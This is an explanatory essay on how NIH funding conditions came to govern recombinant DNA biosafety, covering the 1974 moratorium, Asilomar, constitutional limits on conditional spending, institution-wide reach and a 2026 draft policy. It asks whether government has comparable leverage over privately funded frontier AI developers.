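# Conditions on public research funding in biosafety, and whether government has an equivalent for privately financed frontier AI

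## Background: grants with conditions, biosafety rules and frontier AI

Biosafety is the set of practices that keep laboratory organisms from infecting the people who work with them or escaping the lab. In the United States, many biosafety rules are conditions of research funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds most public biomedical research, tells universities how to handle engineered genetic material, and a university that ignores the rules can lose its grants. In *The Republic of Science Grants* (2025), the law professor Doni Bloomfield points out that this arrangement is odd, because Congress has not given any federal agency the task of regulating biological research, apart from research on deadly pathogens such as smallpox, and NIH took on the job without a mandate.

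Private companies use private capital to build nearly all frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A rule that binds recipients of federal research grants does little to constrain a company that accepts none, so some people conclude that the government has no equivalent of biology's grant conditions for AI. Whether they are right depends on what else AI companies need, who supplies it, and on what terms.

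### Research grants and funding conditions

A research grant is money that a funder gives to support a project, rather than to buy something for its own use. In an interview for Stanford Law School's *U.S. Risking its Scientific Research Edge?*, Lisa Larrimore Ouellette traces the American system to the Second World War, when Vannevar Bush and other scientists persuaded President Franklin Roosevelt to pay for research that might help the war effort. The federal government had never before given substantial sums to outside researchers at universities and firms. The wartime work contributed to radar, penicillin and the atomic bomb. After the war, Democrats and Republicans agreed to continue the funding, with a new National Science Foundation and a much bigger National Institutes of Health.

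Scientists compete for this money by writing proposals. Agency staff check that each proposal fits the program and send it to other scientists for scoring. According to Persuasion's *Trump’s Threat to Scientific Research*, the agency then generally funds proposals in order of rank until the money runs out, and the recipients file progress reports and undergo financial audits. Most recipients are universities, hospitals and nonprofit institutes. NIH had a budget of $48 billion in 2024, and Bloomfield says more than 80 percent goes to grants.

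Public research money comes with funding conditions, which are rules a recipient must follow to get or keep the money. Some protect human volunteers or laboratory animals, and others deal with data sharing or biosafety. The funder enforces them by withholding money, so they depend on leverage, the influence a party has because it can withhold something another party needs. The threat of losing grants is serious for a medical school that runs on NIH funding, but it doesn't affect a company that has no grants.

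Some conditions also extend beyond the project that the government funds. They have institution-wide reach when one grant brings all relevant work at an institution under the rules, whoever pays for that work. A privately funded university laboratory can then have to follow federal safety rules because another researcher at the university has an NIH grant.

### Recombinant DNA and the 1974 moratorium

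The biosafety conditions grew out of a single technique, the making of recombinant DNA, which Cobb (2025) defines in *Money and murder* as molecules created by joining genetic material from different organisms. Talbot describes the steps in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983). Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, alongside their main chromosome. A researcher extracts a plasmid, cuts it open with an enzyme, and uses the same kind of enzyme to cut up DNA from another organism, such as a fly, a frog or a human. When the researcher mixes the two, some plasmids take up a piece of the foreign DNA. The researcher puts such a plasmid back into a bacterium, and every time the bacterium divides, both daughter cells inherit a copy. The foreign piece is usually one gene or less, but the technique can make bacteria produce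 a protein such as insulin.

Much of the worry came from researchers' use of *Escherichia coli* in most of this work. The bacterium also lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg had been building recombinants that contained genes from a tumor virus. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts how a colleague, Robert Pollack, asked what would happen to laboratory workers if those genes got into *E. coli*. Berg had not planned to put them there, but he could not be sure his staff were safe, so he held off. Many of the researchers adopting the technique were biochemists, who tended to treat viruses as chemical reagents and lacked the safety habits of microbiologists. In 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others gave *E.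 coli* a working gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards.

The academy's committee, chaired by Berg, replied publicly with a letter in *Science*. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. The first was building plasmids that could give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The second was linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signers admitted that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that some worthwhile work would suffer. They had no way to punish anyone who went ahead. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library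 of Medicine, all of them observed the moratorium.

The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide what should replace it. According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, they agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers matched to the estimated risk. Some barriers were physical, such as safety cabinets and airlocks, and others were biological, such as bacteria and plasmids unable to survive outside the laboratory. The participants wanted standards to be strict at first and to change as knowledge improved. They ruled out a few experiments for the time being, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and copying genes for toxins.

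### Why the funding agency wrote the rules

The signers of the 1974 letter had asked the director of NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines. That committee first met the day after Asilomar ended.

Unlike a regulator, NIH could also act without a new law. Donald Fredrickson, who became its director in 1975, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the director had long had authority to issue guidelines for the investigators the agency supported, with no duty to hold hearings or invite comment (he held a hearing anyway). The agency had scientific standing and paid for most of the research. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Fredrickson also preferred guidelines to regulations because scientists would accept them more readily and NIH could revise them more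 easily as the evidence changed. But NIH wrote no procedure for amendments into the first version, and by Fredrickson's account it stayed practically frozen for two and a half years.

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected to the choice of agency because he saw an irreconcilable conflict of interest in letting the main funder of the research also regulate it.

NIH released its Guidelines for research with recombinant DNA on June 23, 1976. They now also cover synthetic DNA and RNA. A local Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) reviews the experiments they cover. In its announcement, NIH (1976) applied the Guidelines to its own laboratories and to its grantees and contractors, about 25,000 of whom were to receive copies. It could only hope that everyone else would follow them. The Guidelines were not law, as Johnson (1982) explained in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for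 Congress, but an agency could enforce them against researchers it funded. A committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that only a statute could extend them to all recombinant DNA research in the country, and Congress did not pass one.

### Dual-use research

Participants at Asilomar concentrated on accidents. The historian Matthew Cobb thinks the organizers deliberately kept biological weapons off the agenda, according to *Spineless again*, a post by the campaign group Biosafety Now. Separate policies on deliberate misuse followed decades later.

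Those policies depend on the idea of dual use. A study of how a virus escapes a vaccine can help people design the next vaccine, but it can also help someone defeat the current one. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate life sciences research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. In an older sense, "dual-use" describes technologies with both civilian and military applications. Vermeer (2024) uses this older sense in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, and so classes AI as dual-use but not the genetic engineering of the Asilomar period.

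A narrower category is dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF), which a US policy of July 2026 defines as research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society. The government again used its funding to restrict such work. An executive order of May 2025 told agencies to suspend funding for it, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the 2026 policy prohibits federal support for it. Bloomfield reads the 2025 order as an attempt to govern all pathogen research in the country through the NIH budget, including research that scientists pay for themselves. Earlier rules had a narrower scope. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) criticizes both the NIH Guidelines and the dual-use policies for having applied only to institutions that took government grants, although significant pathogen research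 goes on elsewhere.

### Frontier AI and the companies behind it

A frontier developer is a company or other body that trains frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Training and running these models takes compute, or computing power, which comes from very large numbers of specialized chips in data centers. Much of this capacity belongs to hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large data centers and rent out computing, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Google is therefore both a hyperscaler and a frontier developer. Most other frontier developers rent at least some of their compute, so they depend on a supplier, which is usually another company rather than the government.

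The internet companies that arrived in the 1990s built on publicly funded work. The Defense Department's research agency had set the early internet's agenda, federal agencies had defined its protocols, and universities had used public funding to build its technical foundations. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, argues that AI companies instead built their own foundations, and cites a Stanford estimate that industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable models released in 2024.

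### The argument

The case that government has nothing comparable for AI runs as follows.

1. Federal funding conditions secured biosafety because laboratories depended on federal money.
2. Frontier developers do not depend on public research money.
3. Nothing else that government, or a private party acting in its place, supplies to frontier developers creates a similar dependence with safety terms attached.

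Government therefore has no equivalent of these funding conditions for frontier AI. "Safety terms" here means obligations in a contract, lease, grant or investment that concern the testing, security or release of an AI model.

The claim about biology is partly causal. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on NIH's recombinant DNA committee, came close to making it in his December 2000 foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. Walters wrote that most funding for the research in the 1970s was federal, so researchers were likely to follow a uniform set of federal rules, knowing that they could lose their grants for a breach. But he also credited the committee's open meetings, its broad membership and a director who strongly supported it. Scientists kept to the moratorium when no grant was at stake, which also suggests that funding was not the only factor. However, Fredrickson recalled that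 the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar were weakening by the spring of 1976. The hazards turned out to be smaller than people had feared, so it is hard to say how much any of this improved safety.

The premise concerns only public research money, so it would still be true if a developer sold to the military or built on federal land. The same shift in funding happened earlier in biology, on a smaller scale. According to NIH figures that Walters quoted, federal spending on health research and development nearly doubled between 1986 and 1995, to $13.4 billion, while industry's tripled to $18.6 billion. Walters was already asking whether a committee like NIH's had a role once private investment clearly exceeded public funding.

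The claim that nothing else creates such a dependence is the broadest of the three, and one good counterexample would disprove it. Candidates include government contracts, public computing, federal land, the terms that investors and cloud providers set, and public frontier projects, in which one or more governments own or direct the building of frontier models. To count, a candidate must be something the developer needs and the supplier can in practice withhold. Its terms must also concern safety, so a large contract that covers only price and delivery would not count.

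Even if the argument were sound, government would still have plenty of room to act, because a legislature can impose duties on companies that receive nothing from it. Kim gives the example of genetically modified crops in the 1990s. Governments did not own or control the technology, but they decided which organisms could enter the food system and who had to show that those organisms were safe.

People who agree with Kim that AI's private origins deprived the state of its usual means of control tend to find the argument persuasive. Those who doubt it can point to Vermeer's history, which attributes the success of the first moratorium to shared norms and agreement about the risks in a small community of researchers, rather than to money.

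## What makes a funding condition bind

Suppose a government wants every laboratory that handles a certain virus to keep it behind two locked doors. It could pass a statute and fine any laboratory with only one. It could require a license to hold the virus and refuse the license until the second door is installed. It could own the laboratory and tell its own staff to install the door. Or it could use a funding condition, giving research grants to laboratories with two doors and cutting off funding to any without them.

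Fines and licensing requirements apply to every laboratory in the country, including those that have never received public money. A laboratory that objects to a funding condition, such as a requirement to install a second door, can avoid it by turning down the grant. If a laboratory accepts the condition, breaches it and loses the grant, it can continue the work with other funding, whereas losing its license would force it to stop.

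Government also spends a lot of money without imposing such a rule. When the army buys 1,000 doses of vaccine from the laboratory, it pays for the doses, and the contract need not include a rule about doors. When the tax office sends every laboratory a $1,000 rebate, the rebate is a subsidy without terms because the laboratory owes nothing in return.

The line between a funding condition and an ordinary contract term is blurry. A law review article, *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* (2026), points out that nearly all public spending is conditional in some sense, since even a contract for ten gunboats obliges the builder to deliver gunboats. *Conditional Spending*, an essay on a New York University website, distinguishes buying ordinary goods and services from buying compliance with a policy that the government would normally pursue through regulation and a fine. By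 that test, a clause in the vaccine contract that required two doors throughout the building would be a funding condition, even though the contract is a purchase.

### Six properties

Six properties decide whether a funding condition changes what a recipient does.

1. Dependence: the recipient needs the money.
2. Reach: the rule extends beyond the project that the money pays for.
3. Clarity: the recipient can tell what the rule requires.
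4. Detection: the funder can find out about a breach.
5. Sanction: the funder will really withhold money after a breach.
6. No easy exit: the recipient could not readily replace the money from funders that have no such rule.

A funding condition can achieve a lot when recipients depend on the money, as it did in American hospitals. By the mid-1960s a federal court had held that racial segregation in federally funded hospitals was unconstitutional, but it remained common throughout the South. In 1965 the government made desegregation a condition of payments from Medicare, the new health insurance program for older people. According to *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions*, this helped desegregate most hospitals within months.

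Reach and clarity both mattered in a dispute over military recruiters. Many law schools restricted recruiters' access to students because they objected to the military's policy on homosexuality. Congress responded with the Solomon Amendment, under which a whole university loses certain federal funds if any part of it keeps recruiters out. According to the Supreme Court's judgment in *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights, Inc.* (Justia), an early version required only entry to campuses, and some law schools got around it by having the military interview on the undergraduate campus. The Defense Department insisted on equal treatment, but a district court doubted that the text supported this. Congress then wrote equal access into the statute.

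That breach was easy to detect because a recruiter knows when a law school has turned him away. But people outside a laboratory don't see a door propped open at night, so to detect breaches of that kind the funder needs inspections, honest reports from the institution or a staff member willing to complain.

The usual legal remedy for breaking a funding condition is to stop the money, but agencies often start with something milder. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026) lists options ranging from a notice and a chance to correct the problem, through recovery of money already paid, to debarment, which makes the recipient ineligible for future funds. These sanctions fall on whoever accepted the money. In *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026), a prisoner sought damages from individual prison officials under a statute that bound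 their employer as a recipient of federal funds. The Supreme Court refused because the officials had never agreed to such suits. It suggested that Congress could have funded prisons on condition that they make employees sign separate agreements. Without such an arrangement, a funder has to rely on the institution to discipline its employees.

A recipient's freedom to decline funding helps make a condition lawful, but it also weakens the condition for any recipient that can afford to go without the money. When Grove City, a private college, objected to a condition on federal student aid, the Supreme Court rejected its free-speech claim with little discussion in 1984 because the college could decline the aid.

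### A simple model of compliance

If an institution cares only about money, it complies when

p × F × T > C

where p is the chance that the funder catches and sanctions a breach, F is the yearly funding at risk, T is the number of years of exclusion, and C is the cost of complying. The chance and the cost must cover the same period, such as one year.

A hypothetical university receives $400 million a year in federal research funding. Complying with the safety rules costs it $3 million. If it breaks them, it has a 1% chance of losing all its federal funding for five years. The expected loss is 0.01 × $400 million × 5, or $20 million, so it complies. It would comply at any chance of sanction above 0.15%. Changing just one of these numbers can easily reverse the result.

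| Case | p | F | T | Expected loss | Worth paying $3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal funding at risk | 1% | $400 million | 5 years | $20 million | Yes |
| Only one project's grant at risk | 1% | $2 million | 5 years | $0.1 million | No |
| Other funders would replace 90% of the money | 1% | $40 million | 5 years | $2 million | No |
| The funder rarely catches or punishes anyone | 0.1% | $400 million | 5 years | $2 million | No |

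Dependence and exit both affect F, which should count only the money that the university could not replace. Detection, sanction and clarity affect p. Clarity matters because a funder will struggle to punish a breach of a rule that nobody can interpret. Reach matters in a different way, because if the rule covers only federally funded projects, the university can move a risky experiment to a privately funded laboratory in the same building without breaching the rule.

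The model leaves out reputation and professional norms, which both make compliance more likely than it predicts. A university that caused an outbreak would lose donors, staff and students even if the funder did nothing, and professional norms sustained the 1974 moratorium. The model also assumes that whoever gains from a forbidden experiment would have to find the missing $400 million. But the scientist gains and someone else has to find the money, which makes compliance less likely.

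The agency's reluctance to punish is a more serious omission, because it makes p and F dependent on each other. Cutting off a large research university would end hundreds of projects that the agency itself chose to support, some of them with patients enrolled. The more money a sanction would withhold, the less likely the agency is to impose it, so a smaller sanction can deter more than a larger one. If a breach carried a 10% chance of a one-year suspension of $50 million, the expected loss would be $5 million, more than the cost of complying. For a five-year ban with only a 0.1% chance of being imposed, the expected loss is $2 million.

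### Constitutional limits

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to spend for the general welfare. Since 1936 the Supreme Court has held that this power extends to subjects on which Congress could not legislate directly, so Congress can sometimes pay for behavior it could not require. The Court has set limits on this power, mostly in disputes between the federal government and the states.

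The standard test comes from a case about beer. In 1984 Congress told the secretary of transportation to withhold 5% of certain highway funds from any state where people under 21 could buy alcohol. South Dakota, which sold weak beer to 19-year-olds, sued. Teaching American History's *South Dakota v. Dole* reprints the core of the 1987 opinion, in which Chief Justice William Rehnquist set out what a condition must satisfy:

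- The spending must serve the general welfare, a matter on which courts defer heavily to Congress.
- Congress must state the condition unambiguously, so that a state knows what it is accepting.
- The condition should relate to the federal interest in the program.
- No other part of the Constitution may forbid it.

Rehnquist added that a financial inducement could be so strong that pressure turned into compulsion. He did not think the loss of 5% of some highway grants went that far. He also thought the drinking age was directly related to safe interstate travel, because young people were driving to neighboring states to drink.

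Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about that connection in her dissent, which appears in the National Constitution Center's *South Dakota v. Dole*. She accepted that Congress can require a highway it pays for to be safe, but not that it can use highway money to change a state's rules on loosely related subjects. Her stricter view has not prevailed. The Congressional Research Service calls relatedness a modest limit and notes that the Supreme Court has never struck down a condition for failing it. A rule about handling viruses, attached to a grant for virus research, would probably satisfy even O'Connor. A rule that also covers privately funded work in the same building is further from the grant's purpose, but it looks defensible under the test courts apply.

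*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) supports a broad reading of Congress's power to attach conditions to funding. The Solomon Amendment denied federal funds to universities whose law schools shut out military recruiters, and the law schools argued that this made them choose between their freedom of speech and their universities' funding. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for all eight justices who took part, replied that a funding condition cannot be unconstitutional if Congress could constitutionally impose the same requirement directly. Congress could have ordered universities to admit recruiters under its power to raise armies. The order would not have violated the First Amendment, because it would have governed what law schools did and left them free to say whatever they liked about the military. Likewise, if Congress could require laboratories by statute to have two locked doors, it could make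 them a condition of a grant.

Courts scrutinize conditions on speech more closely. A 2003 law funded overseas work against HIV and AIDS, but only by organizations with a policy explicitly opposing prostitution and sex trafficking. The Supreme Court struck down this requirement in 2013 by six votes to two (SCOTUSblog, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc*). Chief Justice Roberts distinguished conditions that define what a program pays for from conditions that use the money to regulate speech outside the program. An organization cannot hold one view of prostitution while spending federal money and another the rest of the time, so the required policy also restricted what it could say outside the program. The Court had earlier upheld a rule that kept abortion counseling out of federally funded family planning projects, because recipients could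 still offer it separately with other money.

Most biosafety rules govern conduct, such as which cabinet to use or who must review an experiment, and the 2013 decision does little to weaken them. A condition that barred a university from publishing the results of privately funded research would be much more open to challenge under that decision.

The Court finally applied the limit on compulsion in 2012, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*. Congress had expanded Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes that states run largely with federal money. A state that refused the expansion could lose all its federal Medicaid funds, including those for its existing program. In his opinion, reproduced by Teaching American History, Roberts called this "a gun to the head." The threatened loss came to more than 10% of a typical state's budget, whereas South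 Dakota had risked less than half of 1% of its budget. The Court let Congress attach conditions to the new money but barred the government from taking away existing Medicaid funds to punish states that declined it.

A recipient's dependence on federal funding makes a condition effective, but it can also make the condition unconstitutional. This constitutional limit may not apply to private recipients, because it protects states from federal control, and the Congressional Research Service reports that at least one federal court has doubted whether private parties can invoke it. Some courts have adapted the test for public institutions by asking how much of their funding is at risk, so a state university might have an argument that a private one lacks.

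Who wrote the condition also matters, because an agency can impose one only if Congress has given it the authority, and judges can disagree about whether Congress did. When the Justice Department required recipients of policing grants to certify compliance with an immigration law, three federal appeals courts held that the department had exceeded its powers, and a fourth disagreed. This is a potential weak point for biosafety because NIH had no specific mandate for its rules.

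### The fight over university grants

None of the six properties requires a condition to be about safety. In 2025 the Trump administration cut off research funding to Harvard after the university rejected its demands for changes to governance and policy. The administration linked the cuts to Harvard's handling of antisemitism, but Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that they were illegal retaliation and that the research had little connection to discrimination against Jews (Casey and Thanawala, 2026, *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*). Her ruling restored more than $2.6 billion.

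On appeal, the government argued mainly that Harvard had sued in the wrong court. The government's lawyer told the judges on October 5, 2026 that there is "no First Amendment right to money" and that the dispute was about contracts and so belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). The judges appeared skeptical, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court*.

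Two interim Supreme Court orders in 2025, one on education grants and the other on research grants that NIH had terminated, gave the government's argument some support. In the NIH case, four justices sided fully with the government and four sided with the researchers on the terminations, so Justice Amy Coney Barrett's position decided the outcome. She thought a federal district court could probably review the agency's internal guidance, but claims over the terminated grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. A university may therefore have to challenge a policy in one court and pursue its money in another, which makes it harder to resist even an unlawful condition.

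*The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* argues that courts should scrutinize conditions that officials create more closely than those Congress enacts, because officials can aim them at a single institution, change them quickly and keep them secret, with no public debate. Judges have already imposed some limits. In 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts said that the administration could not use a change of policy to rewrite the terms of grants it had already awarded and then cancel the grants (Law360, *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award*).

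Cuts of this kind can also weaken safety conditions. In the compliance model, a university's only reason to obey is that a breach raises its chance of losing money. If the hypothetical university is equally likely to lose its grants whether or not it follows the safety rules, the $3 million it spends on compliance does not protect its funding. It also has a new reason to look for other funders, and the more it finds, the less influence any federal condition has over it.

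## How the NIH recombinant DNA rules bind a whole institution

A university that accepts NIH money for one genetic engineering project must apply the NIH Guidelines to every such project it runs. Under Section I-C of the current edition (April 2024), the Guidelines cover all US research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) conducted at or sponsored by an institution that receives "any support" from NIH for such research. Under Section I-D, they apply regardless of a project's own source of funding.

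This wording sets no minimum grant size, and NIH's *IBC FAQ*, an older guide for biosafety committees, confirms that one NIH-supported project is enough to bind the whole institution. A university can't avoid the rules by paying another American laboratory to do the experiment, because the university would still be the sponsor. An "institution" can be any public or private entity, so a biotechnology company that accepts an NIH grant for recombinant research must also follow the rules in the recombinant research its investors pay for.

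If an institution used NIH funds to develop a gene therapy and later takes part in testing it on people, the Guidelines also cover that trial, even if the institution no longer has a grant. Merely supplying the therapy doesn't count as taking part.

The Guidelines bind a whole institution only if it receives NIH support for recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid research. NIH money for a survey of sleeping habits doesn't count. Outside the United States, the Guidelines cover research that NIH supports and some human trials, but not the rest of an institution's work. A university could therefore avoid the Guidelines by moving a privately funded laboratory experiment to another country, although the host country might have its own rules.

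*Overview of the NIH Guidelines*, a set of training slides from about 2013, explains that NIH applies the rules to a whole institution because biosafety means little unless every investigator there observes it. The slides acknowledge that many NIH grant requirements apply more narrowly. According to UNC-Chapel Hill's *Biological Safety Manual*, the university treats all its recombinant and synthetic nucleic acid research as subject to the Guidelines because some of its researchers have NIH funding.

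The reasoning is sound, because laboratories in one building share corridors, equipment and technicians, and an escaped virus is just as infectious if a charity paid for the work. But the same argument would justify covering an institute with no NIH grant, since its staff and neighbors face the same hazards. The rules reach only institutions where NIH has leverage through its funding, not all those where the risk exists.

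Under an AI rule built this way, a company that accepted one federal grant to train a model would have to follow federal safety terms for all its models, including those that investors paid for.

### One privately funded experiment, step by step

Suppose a charitable foundation pays a university virologist to add a gene for a fluorescent protein to dengue virus, so that infected cells glow under a microscope. NIH contributes nothing to the project, but the Guidelines still apply to it because a researcher in another department has an NIH grant for recombinant DNA work.

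The virologist starts by assessing the risk. NIH sorts disease agents into four Risk Groups, from those that don't cause disease in healthy adults (Group 1) to those likely to cause serious or lethal disease that usually has no treatment (Group 4). Dengue is in Group 2. The virologist then finds the experiment's category in Section III, which determines who has to approve it.

| Experiment | Review under the Guidelines |
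|---|---|
| Giving a microbe a drug resistance it is not known to acquire naturally, if that could make a disease harder to control | The NIH director and the IBC must approve it first, after at least 15 days of public comment |
| Cloning genes for extremely potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin | NIH's Office of Science Policy and the IBC must approve it first |
| Transferring engineered genetic material into human participants | The IBC at the trial site must approve it first, alongside any other approvals the trial needs |
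| Adding genes to agents in Risk Groups 2 to 4, and much work with whole animals | The IBC must approve it first |
| Lower-risk work outside the other categories | The investigator notifies the IBC when the work starts, and the IBC reviews it afterwards |
| Exempt work | None |

The experiments that need NIH's own approval resemble those the signers of the 1974 letter asked scientists to postpone, which also involved drug resistance and toxins. But NIH now exempts most work with *E. coli* K-12, a strain of the bacterium that caused much of the original worry.

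The dengue project adds a gene to a Group 2 agent, so the virologist needs the IBC's approval before starting. The application must describe the source of the DNA, the inserted sequence, the virus and any carrier used to deliver the gene, the protein the gene will produce, and the proposed containment.

The IBC must have at least five members. Two of them must have no other tie to the university and must represent the surrounding community, as local health officials might. Anyone who works on the project or has a direct financial interest in it must stay out of the decision. The committee independently assesses the containment the project needs and examines the facilities, procedures and staff training. Since June 2025 the university has also had to post the minutes of the committee's meetings online, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*,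 a chapter of the agency's grants policy.

Containment runs from Biosafety Level 1 (BL1) to BL4, the strictest. Each level combines laboratory practices, safety equipment and building features. Adding genes to a Group 2 agent usually requires BL2. The committee can require stricter containment, but with few exceptions it needs NIH's permission to accept less.

Some months later, the virologist wants to infect mice with the glowing virus. The change needs new approval, and NIH recommends stricter containment for injecting animals with dengue than for growing it in cells. If the committee chooses BL3, the university must also have a Biological Safety Officer, whose duties include periodically inspecting laboratories.

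If a technician jabs a finger with a contaminated needle, the laboratory must report it to NIH immediately. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* web page, which summarizes the current requirements, laboratories must immediately report any overt exposure at BL2. At BL3 and BL4, they must also immediately report potential exposures, which might include a torn glove. The university has 30 days to report other significant accidents, illnesses, problems and violations.

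Suppose the virologist had started the mouse work without waiting for the committee. Anyone who found out could tell NIH and the university. The university would have to correct the problem and send NIH a full report with its recommended action. The *IBC FAQ* says NIH staff usually then judge whether the university's response is adequate and recommend any further steps.

Section I-D gives NIH two main options beyond making recommendations. It can suspend, limit or end its funding for recombinant and synthetic nucleic acid research at the university, under its parent department's procedures. Or it can require the university to get prior NIH approval for any or all such projects. If NIH funded the project, it could start by withdrawing that project's grant. The dengue project has no NIH grant, so any cut would affect other researchers, who may have done nothing wrong.

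This gives the virologist's colleagues a reason to care what happens in the dengue laboratory, but it also makes NIH more reluctant to carry out the threat. Requiring advance approval partly avoids this problem, because it delays the university's work without taking away funding, and NIH can apply it directly to the dengue project.

The formal penalty is also smaller than in the compliance model, where the hypothetical university could lose all $400 million of its yearly federal research funding. Section I-D puts only NIH's funding for recombinant and synthetic nucleic acid research at risk. With a 1% chance of a five-year exclusion and a yearly compliance cost of $3 million, the threat alone makes compliance worthwhile only if the university receives more than $60 million a year of that funding. A large medical school might well receive that much, but a small college wouldn't, although it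 would probably also spend less on compliance.

### How guidelines become binding

The NIH Guidelines are mandatory for institutions with relevant funding, and the training slides state that the word "does not mean 'optional'." NIH encourages institutions without such funding to follow the rules voluntarily.

NIH publishes the Guidelines, and its grants policy makes compliance with them a term of each relevant award. A university that accepts the award must set up an IBC, train its staff and make sure its investigators comply. The virologist in the example has no agreement with NIH, and the university enforces the rules as the virologist's employer, through its own policies.

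Other funders can adopt the NIH Guidelines instead of writing their own biosafety rules. An agency can require compliance in its award terms and rely on a committee that many universities already have. Florida Atlantic University's *Federal Regulations* says that other federal agencies, and even private funders, may make the Guidelines a condition of their support. It adds that local ordinances and state or federal regulations can require compliance whether or not an institution has NIH money.

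The Department of Agriculture went further and helped write the rules. Staff from NIH and the department's research service met over six months to revise the containment rules for plants and animals so that NIH could incorporate them into the Guidelines (Federal Register, 1994). In 1987, NIH's recombinant DNA advisory committee appointed a group to consider the drafts. With shared rules, a university doesn't have to meet two different standards in the same greenhouse.

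The penalties in Section I-D apply only to NIH funds, so another agency that adopts the Guidelines has to enforce them through its own grants. Whether that agency's condition covers the rest of the campus depends on how it words the award.

Working this way gives NIH a lot of flexibility. The Guidelines (NIH, 2024) list 28 amendments since 1994. The director can change them after as little as 15 days of public comment, and the Office of Science Policy can make smaller decisions itself, such as setting containment for an experiment the text doesn't cover. Still, an easy procedure doesn't guarantee regular updates. The list shows no amendments between January 2002 and September 2009.

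To cover new techniques, NIH requires institutions to follow the intent of the Guidelines as well as the specifics, since nobody can foresee every experiment. If an experiment falls outside the text, the institutional biosafety committee (IBC) can't let it begin until NIH has set a containment level. This makes the rules harder to evade but less clear. According to the training slides, leaving matters to an institution's discretion can create uncertainty about what NIH expects.

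NIH gives up most of a regulator's usual powers. Section I-D provides for no fines, and NIH can't use it to close a privately funded laboratory. NIH could refuse advance approval for the dengue project, but a university willing to lose its NIH funding for recombinant research could go ahead anyway.

NIH also does little routine inspection itself. Parts of the agency certify BL4 laboratories, the strictest kind, and inspect them periodically. They can inspect other laboratories that work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids when they think it necessary. But for most laboratories, NIH depends on the university's committee and safety officer, and on people reporting their own accidents. Separate federal regulations govern work with select agents (a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins), regardless of who funds it.

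### The 2026 draft Biosafety Policy

On August 19, 2026, NIH published a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) defines its subject as biomedical laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves any of the following:

- unmodified bacteria, viruses, fungi or parasites that cause human disease
- genetically modified cells, viruses or organisms, other than plants
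- toxins, prions and other proteins that clump together in a similar way
- cells or organisms, other than plants, that contain any of these

Whether the current Guidelines apply depends on the technique used. If the foundation paid the virologist to study ordinary dengue virus, with no engineered genetic material, the Guidelines wouldn't apply, even though the virus could infect the technician just as easily. The draft would cover that work, but would no longer cover genetically modified plants or plant pathogens that don't cause human disease.

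The draft would also broaden the range of grants that trigger the policy. Any NIH funding, even a grant for a survey of sleeping habits, would bring an institution's privately funded work under the policy. This fits NIH's rationale better than the present rule does, because a laboratory's hazards don't depend on whether a colleague's grant involves recombinant DNA. But it weakens the connection between the grant and the condition, which might give grounds for a legal challenge. NIH also plans to apply the policy to existing awards, which could lead to a separate dispute, given the 2026 ruling against rewriting the terms of grants already awarded and then canceling them.

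NIH has proposed requiring a more formal commitment from universities. At present, an institution registers its IBC with NIH and updates the membership every year. The proposal would replace this with a written assurance that the institution will comply, submitted by an official authorized to represent it (NIH, 2026). NIH would have to approve the assurance, which would last four years. According to CITI Program (2026), a company that trains research staff, covered research could not proceed until NIH approved the assurance.

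The assurance would work a little like a license, because NIH could hold up research without waiting for a breach. That power looks more usable than the threat to end grants. But an institution with no NIH funding wouldn't need an assurance, as it would a real license.

Incident reporting would change. Institutions would tell NIH about confirmed or potential laboratory infections, releases that could endanger the community, all incidents at BL3 and BL4, and BL2 incidents that call for agent-specific treatment. They would also report violations at any level, such as working without the IBC's approval. CITI Program says institutions would have 24 hours to report a serious incident and 30 days to submit a complete report. This would be much faster than today for violations, but would make less difference for exposures, many of which laboratories already have to report immediately.

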